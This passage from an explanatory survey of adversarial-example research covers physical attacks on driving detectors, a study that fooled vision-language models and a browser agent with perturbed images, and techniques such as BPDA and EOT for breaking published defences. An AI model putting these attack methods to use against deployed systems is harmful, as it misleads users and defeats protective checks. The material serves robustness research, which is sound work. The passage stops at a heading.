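A dash marks speeds at which the car did not stop reliably for unaltered signs. The 10% result also required an extra penalty that makes the pattern smoother. Correcting only the distribution of sizes gave an average of 20%, correcting only the range gave 28%, and correcting both gave about 70%. As with the single-view patterns of 2017, the attacks that proved harmless had not been designed for the test conditions.

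The original result also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², the car takes about 36 m to stop from 35 mph, so it needs to see the sign at distances where the old attack worked well. Under two of the tracker settings that Wang and colleagues tried, the uncorrected attack on YOLOv5 then caused violations in 20% and 50% of runs. The T-shirt did better than the signs. Without correction, it led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds, although in this test the researchers pasted the pattern into video instead of printing it.

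All of these figures come from a simulation that deleted each detection independently, whereas a real detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The tracker responds to runs of hits and runs of misses, so this difference could shift the results in either direction. A car that also used a map or laser ranging would have other evidence of a junction or a pedestrian.

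Largely the same group then tested commercial sign-recognition systems in a 2025 study. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected from the academic results. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory for some distance. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work almost continuously until the car has passed, so a high average success rate over frames isn't enough.

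### Models that answer questions about pictures

Most attack methods have only been used on digital images. Yan and Yin (2025) list 50 classical methods in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and mark only two as physical: EOT and the iterative method used to make the printed images of 2016. But many AI systems now receive pictures as files from web pages, social media posts and screenshots, so attacks on them don't need to survive being printed and photographed.

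Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They had no access to the models' weights, so they ran PGD on several public CLIP networks, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when an image and caption match. The attack moved an image's numbers towards those of a chosen target and relied on the effect transferring to the vision-language models. It also applied random changes to the image at each step. This resembles the sampling in EOT, but its purpose was to help the image fool unfamiliar networks rather than survive a change of view.

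Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, so that each person would be mistaken for each of the other nine. They then asked four models who was in the picture.

| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
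| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

This test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people. Both were among the six models in another test, which judged whether eight famous historical photographs showed real events. After Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs to resemble the phrase "fake news", the models called the events fake in 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (a Gemini model) of trials. These results are harder to interpret than those of the naming test, because the photographs really had been altered and a model might have called a picture fake because it detected the noise.

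Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, by giving it a screenshot of shopping results for smartwatches. For one listing, they had altered a picture of a toy watch made of sweets to resemble an Apple Watch. The agent recommended that product and described it as more premium than its competitors. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

Text in the image was the main obstacle to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model they tried read the text and answered correctly. The attack worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again if the question directed the model to the text. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual, and even then the answers often mentioned the name on the box. Long answers could also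 expose the attack, because their explanations sometimes named the target object, which the user couldn't see.

Zhang and colleagues sent every image as a file. Their alterations were small, like those that printing and rescaling had destroyed in the experiments of 2016 and 2017. An assistant that receives images from a phone's or robot's camera would get the same picture at an unknown distance and angle and in unknown light. To fool it, an attacker would probably need a stronger pattern, optimised over those conditions as well as over several networks.

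## February 2018: why gradient attacks fail on some defences, and how to repair them

In the attacks on road signs and clothing, the changes of view came from the outside world. A defender can also introduce such changes by randomly transforming every image before the network classifies it. By early 2018 researchers had proposed many defences of this and other kinds, often with tests in which gradient attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients*, which first circulated that February, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued that many of these attacks had failed because their gradients were useless, and described ways to get better ones.

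### Broken defences in 2016 and 2017

Defensive distillation had stopped the attacks its designers tried, but adversarial examples still existed. In July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner made a distilled network give a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of handwritten-digit images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. They slightly modified a standard attack, mainly by shrinking the logits before the softmax.

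This works because distillation divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, during training and removes the division afterwards. The network therefore learns logits about T times larger than usual. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

If the logits of two classes are 5 apart, the losing class has a probability of about 0.7%, and the slope of that probability is large enough for an attack to use. If the logits are 500 apart, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its slope to zero. Taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't help, because the rounding has already discarded the information. The attack then has no gradient to follow, although the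 nearest adversarial example may be as close as before.

As Carlini and Wagner raised T from 1 to 100, an older attack succeeded less often, as the defence's designers had reported. But the size of the change their own attack needed had almost no correlation with T (−0.05). The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues named the general problem "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. By their definition, it produces a model that "does not have useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the same neighbour closest, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero, though other nearby images may still get the wrong label.

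An attacker can often find those images with a different model. Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks. They then applied it to a substitute network trained to imitate the distilled one, and the resulting examples fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures they tested. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises this result, arguing that a transfer attack can evade a defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions.

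Other researchers had meanwhile tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them, using a loss function written for each one. Five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

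The detector that held up best ran the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and rejected an image if the outputs disagreed too much. It caught 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner first attacked a single function that combined the classifier and the detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They then sampled K versions of the network, each with its own fixed set of switched-off neurons, and minimised the average loss over all K. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

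The successful attack is close to EOT, but it averages over networks instead of views. Like the ensemble of five fixed scales, it uses a fixed set instead of drawing new samples at every step. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the average distortion needed for an undefended network, though the changes were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

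### Rounding, and gradients that don't exist

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They distinguish this from cases where a network learns misleading gradients during training. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined and describe three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

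A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. The simplest case is a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so the slope there is zero. But 0.46 becomes 0.5, which may change the classifier's answer.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses a staircase function like this one to inflate CLEVER, a score that was meant to be a lower limit on the change needed to fool a network. The problem therefore affects both attacks and methods that estimate robustness from gradients.

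The repair for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write g for the preprocessing step and f for the classifier, so the defended model computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of f multiplied by the slope of g. The slope of f is fine, but the slope of g is zero or doesn't exist. Many preprocessing steps are meant to leave the picture looking much the same, however, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input unchanged, called the identity, has a slope of 1. BPDA uses this 1 in place of the slope of g:

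∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x′ is approximately ∇ᵤ f(u) at u = g(x′)

One step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Apply the real g to the current image x′ and run the classifier on the result.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the slopes with respect to g(x′).
3. Use these as the slopes with respect to x′, as if g had changed nothing.
4. Move x′ by an ordinary PGD step.

In the rounding example, suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.05 and the classifier's score for the target has a slope of 3 at 0.4. The true slope at 0.42 is zero, so ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA uses the slope of 3 and raises the pixel by 0.02, to 0.44. The classifier still receives 0.4, so its score does not change. The next step raises the pixel to 0.46, and the classifier receives 0.5.

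The code can be very short. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for JPEG compression, which also rounds numbers. The forward function compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward function returns the incoming gradient unchanged. This special case, called the straight-through estimator, is older than BPDA.

The identity can also replace a differentiable step whose gradient takes a lot of computation. Some recent defences clean each image with a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise in many small stages. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) attacks such a defence as if the cleaning were the identity, because exact gradients take too much time and memory. This ignores the cleaning's effect on the gradient, so a failure of this attack is weaker evidence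 of robustness than a failure with exact gradients.

### Thermometer encoding

The identity doesn't work when the output of a step has a different format from its input. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer. With l levels, entry k of the row is

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The defence's designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But each digit stays constant as the input changes, except for one jump, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

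The general form of BPDA replaces such a step, on the backward pass only, with any smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.68, the ten entries of τ̂ are 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and four zeros. Rounding these up gives the thermometer code, 1111110000. (The paper describes this as rounding down, which would give ten zeros, but the error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slopes of τ̂.) The first six entries rise at the same rate as x, so each has a slope of 1, while the last four have a slope of zero.

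Suppose backpropagation through the network gives slopes of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.4 for the first six entries. BPDA adds these up and assigns the pixel a slope of 0.9. The attack raises the pixel in steps of 0.01, and once the pixel passes 0.7, the code changes to 1111111000. The network's next output and gradient come from this new code.

The approximation is rough. The seventh entry, the one that changed, had a slope of zero in τ̂ and so contributed nothing to the decision. The attack relied on the network responding similarly to neighbouring entries. A pixel at 0.66 couldn't have changed its code within the usual budget of 0.031, since the nearest thresholds are 0.6 and 0.7. Even so, BPDA reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training to 0%, whereas the designers' attack had reduced it to 50%.

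BPDA keeps the real step on the forward pass and uses τ̂ only on the backward pass, so each gradient is computed from the defended model's actual output. Using τ̂ on both passes would attack a different network, one that is smooth throughout, and an image that fools it may not fool the real one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that replacing the step in both directions made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defence. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each of its gradients is slightly wrong.

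### Random defences

A defence produces stochastic gradients when it transforms the input at random or switches off random parts of the network. Each run gives a correct gradient, but only for that run's random values, and the next run uses different ones.

Suppose a defence picks at random from four equally likely settings. Raising a certain pixel helps the attack in one setting, with a slope of +3, and hurts it in the other three, with a slope of −0.5 in each. The average slope is (3 − 1.5)/4, or about +0.38, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But an attacker who samples only one setting gets a negative slope three times out of four, and then lowers the pixel.

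Taking more steps won't correct this. The gradient from a single draw is unbiased, but PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only its sign. It takes one step up for every three steps down, so the pixel drifts in the wrong direction. The attacker has to average the gradients from several draws before taking the sign. The average has the correct sign about 76% of the time with 10 draws and about 96% with 40.

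This averaging is EOT, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use to maximise the expected loss over the defence's random choices, with new samples at every step. One of their examples is stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons in every layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step from a single draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that averaging ten gradients per step was enough to get useful directions. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made some gradients explode, so one defence can have more than one type of obfuscated gradient.

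To attack a randomised defence, the attacker does the same calculation as for the turtle, looking for the x′ that does best on average over random transformations t drawn from T. Athalye and colleagues had to choose the turtle's texture before t was set by the angle, the light and the printer's errors. An attacker facing a randomised defence likewise has to choose the image before the defender's program draws t. The EOT formula doesn't depend on where t comes from. If the defence randomises the network instead of the image, the attacker averages over versions of the network.

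In a white-box attack on a defence, the attacker can read T from the code and draw samples from exactly the right distribution. This is an advantage over the labsix group, who could only guess the distribution of printing errors and lighting.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss surface of a defence that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions. The surface was full of sharp spikes, where a gradient attack would soon get stuck. Using the same random values for every run made it much smoother. Averaging over many runs also revealed the broad slopes, although small spikes remained.

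Some defences are both random and impossible to differentiate. One from 2018 deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with a separate optimisation. Against such a defence, the attacker can draw several sets of random values, compute a BPDA gradient for each and average the gradients. *TARO* (2026) still uses this combination, testing a new cleaning method with 50 BPDA steps and 15 random samples.

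### Long loops and a change of variable

Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from defences that process an image in a long loop. By the chain rule, the slope through the whole loop is the product of the slopes of its steps. Over 100 steps, that product is about 0.00003 if each slope is 0.9, and about 14,000 if each is 1.1. In either case, the attacker can't learn much from the gradient about which way to change the image, even though every step is differentiable.

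BPDA can help here too, by skipping the loop on the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also propose reparameterisation, which removes the loop from the calculation altogether. As before, g is the preprocessing step and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then sets x = h(z) and optimises z instead of x. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the gradient never has to pass through g.

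For example, suppose inputs are points on a plane and a defence moves each one, in many small steps, to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker can use h(z) = (cos z, sin z), which always gives a point on the circle, and search over the angle z. The defence's loop leaves these points unchanged, and the slopes of sine and cosine are easy to compute.

The real case was Defense-GAN, a defence for images of handwritten digits. It uses a generator G, a neural network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic digit. To clean an image x, the defence searches for the z whose output G(z) is closest to x, and then classifies G(z). The search is a loop of gradient steps, but G itself is an ordinary network, so the attacker can use it as h. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved

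minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The first term keeps the generated digit close to the original, and c sets the balance between the two. They ran 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and found adversarial examples for every image. The average distortion was about 1.5 times that for an undefended classifier.

These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN but not the actual one. The attack depends on g leaving G(z) unchanged, but when the real search is given an image the generator produced, it often settles on a slightly different one, which removes the attack. Defense-GAN's protection therefore comes partly from errors in its own search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA against the actual defence instead, with only partial success. The reparameterised attack still shows that the principle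 behind the defence is unsound, because the generator can produce adversarial digits.

### Five warning signs

A researcher may build a defence without knowing that it masks gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five test results that should raise suspicion, because each would be very unlikely if the gradient attack were working properly.

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so it has probably got stuck |
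| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradients must be misleading |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | Without a limit, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | Following a useful slope should beat trying 100,000 or more random points |
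| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger region contains the smaller one and many more images |

Several of the broken defences had shown these signs in their designers' own tests. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had an accuracy of 80% under the white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. When Defense-GAN's designers tried an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image, it succeeded on only 30% of images against their weakest model and fewer than 5% against their strongest. Mądry and colleagues had checked their adversarially trained networks for all five signs, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients.

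Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a case that they say the usual checks can't detect. Many attacks maximise the logit of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. Sometimes raising the first and lowering the second require moving the input in opposite directions, and the attack follows the steeper slope even though no adversarial example lies that way. In their example, the input starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 either way. The correct class's logit falls fastest to the right, so the attack goes to +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

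Label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces a single label with a mix of probabilities, can have this effect. Ma and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. With label smoothing, accuracy under PGD was 10.86%. An attack that first worked on each logit separately reduced this to 0% too, so label smoothing had not made the network more robust.

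Ma and colleagues tested their attack on 17 published defences, all based on adversarial training. It lowered the robust accuracy of six by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best single attack. The risk of overestimating robustness is smaller for a tester who combines several attacks. When Ma and colleagues compared their combination with AutoAttack, another combination of attacks, the largest difference on any defence was 0.4 points.

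Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic measurements. To detect stochastic gradients, for instance, they compute the loss at 100 random points very close to an image and raise a flag if it varies by 10% or more on average. When the flag is raised, they recommend trying EOT. They caution that a stronger attack might still succeed even if no flag appears.

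## 2018 to 2020: the re-test of nine published defences, and an error found in it

ICLR accepted 13 papers on defences against adversarial examples for its 2018 conference, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine of the defences. They left out defences that came with a mathematical proof and one whose designers claimed security only against black-box attacks. They concluded that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the seventh partially.

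In the first version of their paper, dated 1 February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that they had examined "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018" and that seven of eight had the problem. Later versions narrow the claim to defences whose white-box security is claimed but not proved, and add a ninth defence, cascade adversarial training.

They tested each defence on data on which its designers had claimed it was robust. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images, with a randomly chosen target class for each.

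| Defence | Data | Budget | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 79% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 32.8% | 0% |
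| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 76.7% | 9% (later found invalid) |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Over 95%, with no limit on the change | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 16% | No reduction |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so it is fair to call 9% accuracy a complete break. The figures in the last two columns come from different attacks and sometimes different networks, so the size of each drop is only approximate.

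### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence whose random changes to an image closely resemble those EOT was designed to handle. It enlarges each image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. By their count, this gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining and does little harm to accuracy on ordinary images. With it, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the images it had got right without it.

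They repeated the argument made about changes of view from 2015 to 2017, but now the defender made the change. In one experiment they computed adversarial examples for images 330 pixels wide and then enlarged them to 331. This raised Inception v3's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 2.6% to 97.8%.

Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence. One of their attacks ignored the randomisation, another used a single fixed pattern, and the strongest optimised one image against 21 patterns at once. These were five sizes in five positions each, except that the largest size fits in only one position. Inception v3 with the defence had these accuracies:

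| Attack method | Defence ignored | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for the smallest change that fools the network, which partly explains why resizing so often undid its effect. The fast gradient sign method, which always makes the largest change allowed, was the most effective attack here, although it takes only one step.

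The last column should have been a warning, because going from one pattern to 21 cut accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 30 points. The network also classified only 0.6% of the attacked images correctly under those 21 patterns. The attack's failures came from patterns outside that set, as one would expect of an attack on a fixed ensemble.

Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attacker would use all 12,528 patterns, but that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". Their worry would be reasonable if each step needed every pattern, but EOT only needs an estimate of the average gradient. The error of that estimate depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many patterns exist. With ten new patterns per step, an attack of 1,000 steps computes 10,000 gradients, fewer than one step over all 12,528 patterns would. The labsix group had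 already optimised over continuous ranges of angles, which contain infinitely many views.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied EOT with a budget of 0.031 and got the target label for every image. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The 32.8% comes from an attack with a larger budget, about 0.039, so the comparison understates the difference between the two attacks.

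The 0% reported by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applies only to random resizing and padding on an ordinary network. They give no result for the strongest version of the defence, in which Xie and colleagues combined their random layers with a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. This combination kept 86.1% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack on 21 patterns. A variant came second of 107 entries in a defence contest at the NIPS conference in 2017, with a score of 0.924, while the trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Because the contest ran every defence against the same 156 attacks, this is good evidence that randomisation helps against attacks designed for other models, but little evidence about how it performs against an adaptive attack.

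### Random crops and borrowed patches

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways to clean an image before classifying it. Three were familiar: averaging predictions over 30 random crops, reducing each colour to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other two, which they considered the best, rebuild the image.

Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest with the smoothest picture that fits them. Image quilting replaces the picture piece by piece with patches of 5 by 5 pixels from a database of a million patches taken from unaltered photographs. For each piece it finds the most similar patches, and its random version picks one of the ten closest.

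Quilting is appealing because the classifier never receives a pixel that the attacker has touched. But the attacker's pixels still determine which clean patches the defence selects, so an attacker can try to make it select a combination that the classifier gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues thought that randomness was especially important to a strong defence, because an attacker would have to change the prediction for the whole distribution of images that the defence might produce. Two-pixel examples show why this is harder than changing the prediction for one image. But this is exactly the problem that EOT solves, and Athalye and Sutskever had published a method for it six months before the January 2018 version of Guo and colleagues' paper.

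Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each transformation separately. They used EOT against random crops. Colour reduction and JPEG compression involve rounding but no randomness, so BPDA was enough. The two rebuilding methods are random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them averaged BPDA gradients over random draws. The attacks reached the target label on every image, and the accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0%.

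They did this within the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The re-test gives that budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.005 in its table of results but 0.05 in its text. Guo and colleagues divide the size of the change by the size of the image, and their smallest value on that scale is 0.01. For an image with typical pixel values around 0.5, this comes to 0.005, so the figure in the text is probably a misprint. A change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 256 brightness steps.

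Guo and colleagues had a fair objection to the re-test, because their experiments assumed an attacker they called gray-box, who has the network and its weights but doesn't know that the defence exists. Their defences did well in that setting. Against DeepFool, a combination of crops, smoothing and quilting kept 51.5% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for the network trained on adversarial examples from several models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report in a footnote that Guo and colleagues added, in private correspondence, that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the quilting process.

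But their paper claims more than the experiments support. They set out to find defences that still work when the attacker knows something about the strategy, and criticised earlier ones for failing when the attacker adapts. They also argued that a random, non-differentiable transformation is hard to attack even when the attacker knows it. The re-test disproves this argument but does not affect the gray-box results. How useful those results are depends on whether a defender can keep the method secret, which is difficult once it has been published with code.

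### Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Thermometer encoding looked like the largest advance of the group. Buckman and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) that, with adversarial training, it raised the best known accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also got about 80% with the designers' attack, but they reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA.

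That is well below the 47% that an adversarially trained network scores without the encoding. The designers had trained their network on examples from their own attack, which was weak because it couldn't get good gradients through the encoding. The network therefore learnt to resist those examples but not the stronger ones that BPDA finds. A defence that blocks gradients can make adversarial training less effective, as well as testing less reliable.

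PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, PixelDefend changes each image, within a fixed limit, to make it as probable as possible. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for an ordinary classifier protected this way. They dismissed an attack through the whole process, saying that it would need too much computation and that its gradients would vanish. BPDA avoids both problems, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than the network had alone.

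The re-test partially broke one defence, Defense-GAN. BPDA succeeded on 45% of the digits, leaving 55% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it looks beside the CIFAR-10 results, because digits are a much easier task and the designers had not shown that the method works on colour photographs. In their talk at ICML in July 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggested Defense-GAN as a challenge for other researchers.

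### A detector that was not meant as a defence

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If doubling the distance takes in four times as many neighbours, the dimension is 2, as on a flat surface. If it takes in eight times as many, the dimension is log 8 / log 2 = 3. Ma, Li and colleagues argued in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) that ordinary images lie close to a surface with few dimensions, and that an attack pushes an image off this surface into a region with many more. In their illustration, the estimated LID is 1.53 for a normal point and 4.36 for an adversarial one.

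In practice they estimate the value from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours in a small batch:

LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]

They did this at every layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. The classifier distinguished adversarial images from normal ones under five attacks. They also tried an attack that penalised a high LID, and it never succeeded.

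Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to changes in the neighbours. The gradient shows how to adjust the distances to the current k neighbours, but as the image moves, other images take their place. They got around this by ignoring the detector and computing examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. With a budget of 0.015, these examples cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

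Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report that Ma, Li and colleagues told them LID was not intended as a defence. The March 2018 version of the LID paper likewise states that its aim is to describe adversarial examples. It leaves detection under "attack variations" to future work, including different levels of confidence, which is the variation that defeated the detector.

The objection is mostly right, so counting LID among six broken defences is a little unfair to Ma, Li and colleagues, although they had also presented the detector as better than earlier ones and tested an adaptive attack on it. Leaving it out would change the result to six of eight defences relying on obfuscated gradients, five of them broken completely and one partially. The scientific finding affects their paper more than the count does. If confident adversarial examples have an ordinary LID, a high LID may be a by-product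 of particular attacks and not a property of adversarial examples in general.

### The two defences that held

Both surviving defences train the network on adversarial examples. Cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, takes some of these examples from a network trained earlier, and also trains the new network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version.

Neither method hides the gradient. The trained network is an ordinary differentiable function without random steps, so attacking it does not require BPDA or EOT. Attacks succeed on many images, but only about as often as the designers had reported, because the designers had already tested with strong attacks. Na and colleagues, for example, used Carlini and Wagner's attack.

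A defence could therefore survive the re-test without being strong, as long as its claim was accurate. Cascade adversarial training kept only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also note that adversarial training had proved difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

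### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) puts the randomness inside the network. At each layer, the defence draws neurons at random, with probability proportional to the size of each neuron's output. It zeroes the neurons it never draws and scales up the others to compensate.

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons with outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the defence makes four draws. The largest output has a 40% chance of being picked in each draw, so it is kept with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The smallest has a 10% chance in each draw and is kept with probability 34%. To leave the average unchanged, the defence divides each kept output by its probability of being kept. The smallest output therefore becomes 2.9 in about a third of runs and zero in the rest.

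A single run is therefore quite noisy, so Dhillon and colleagues ran the network several times on each image and averaged the outputs. They mention this in one sentence of the paper.

The designers also wrote that an attacker who knows the defence should follow the expected gradient over the random choices and estimate it by sampling, which is the same calculation as EOT. Most of their tests took one gradient step, averaged over 100 samples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that the designers had tested only single steps, but the published paper also contains an iterative attack with ten samples per step. The re-testers may have worked from an earlier draft.

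These are the results of the iterative attack, with the budget in brightness steps:

| Network under attack | Where the gradients came from | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The same network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | The pruned network, ten samples per step | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned | The ordinary network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

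In the last row, an attacker who ignored the pruning did much more damage than one who took it into account, which should not happen if the second attacker's gradients are any good. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to iterative attacks on the pruned network being noisy and computationally demanding. They are probably right, but that means the 76.7% reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

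Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that their own attack, which averaged ten gradients per step, reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When they counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

### The correction of October 2020

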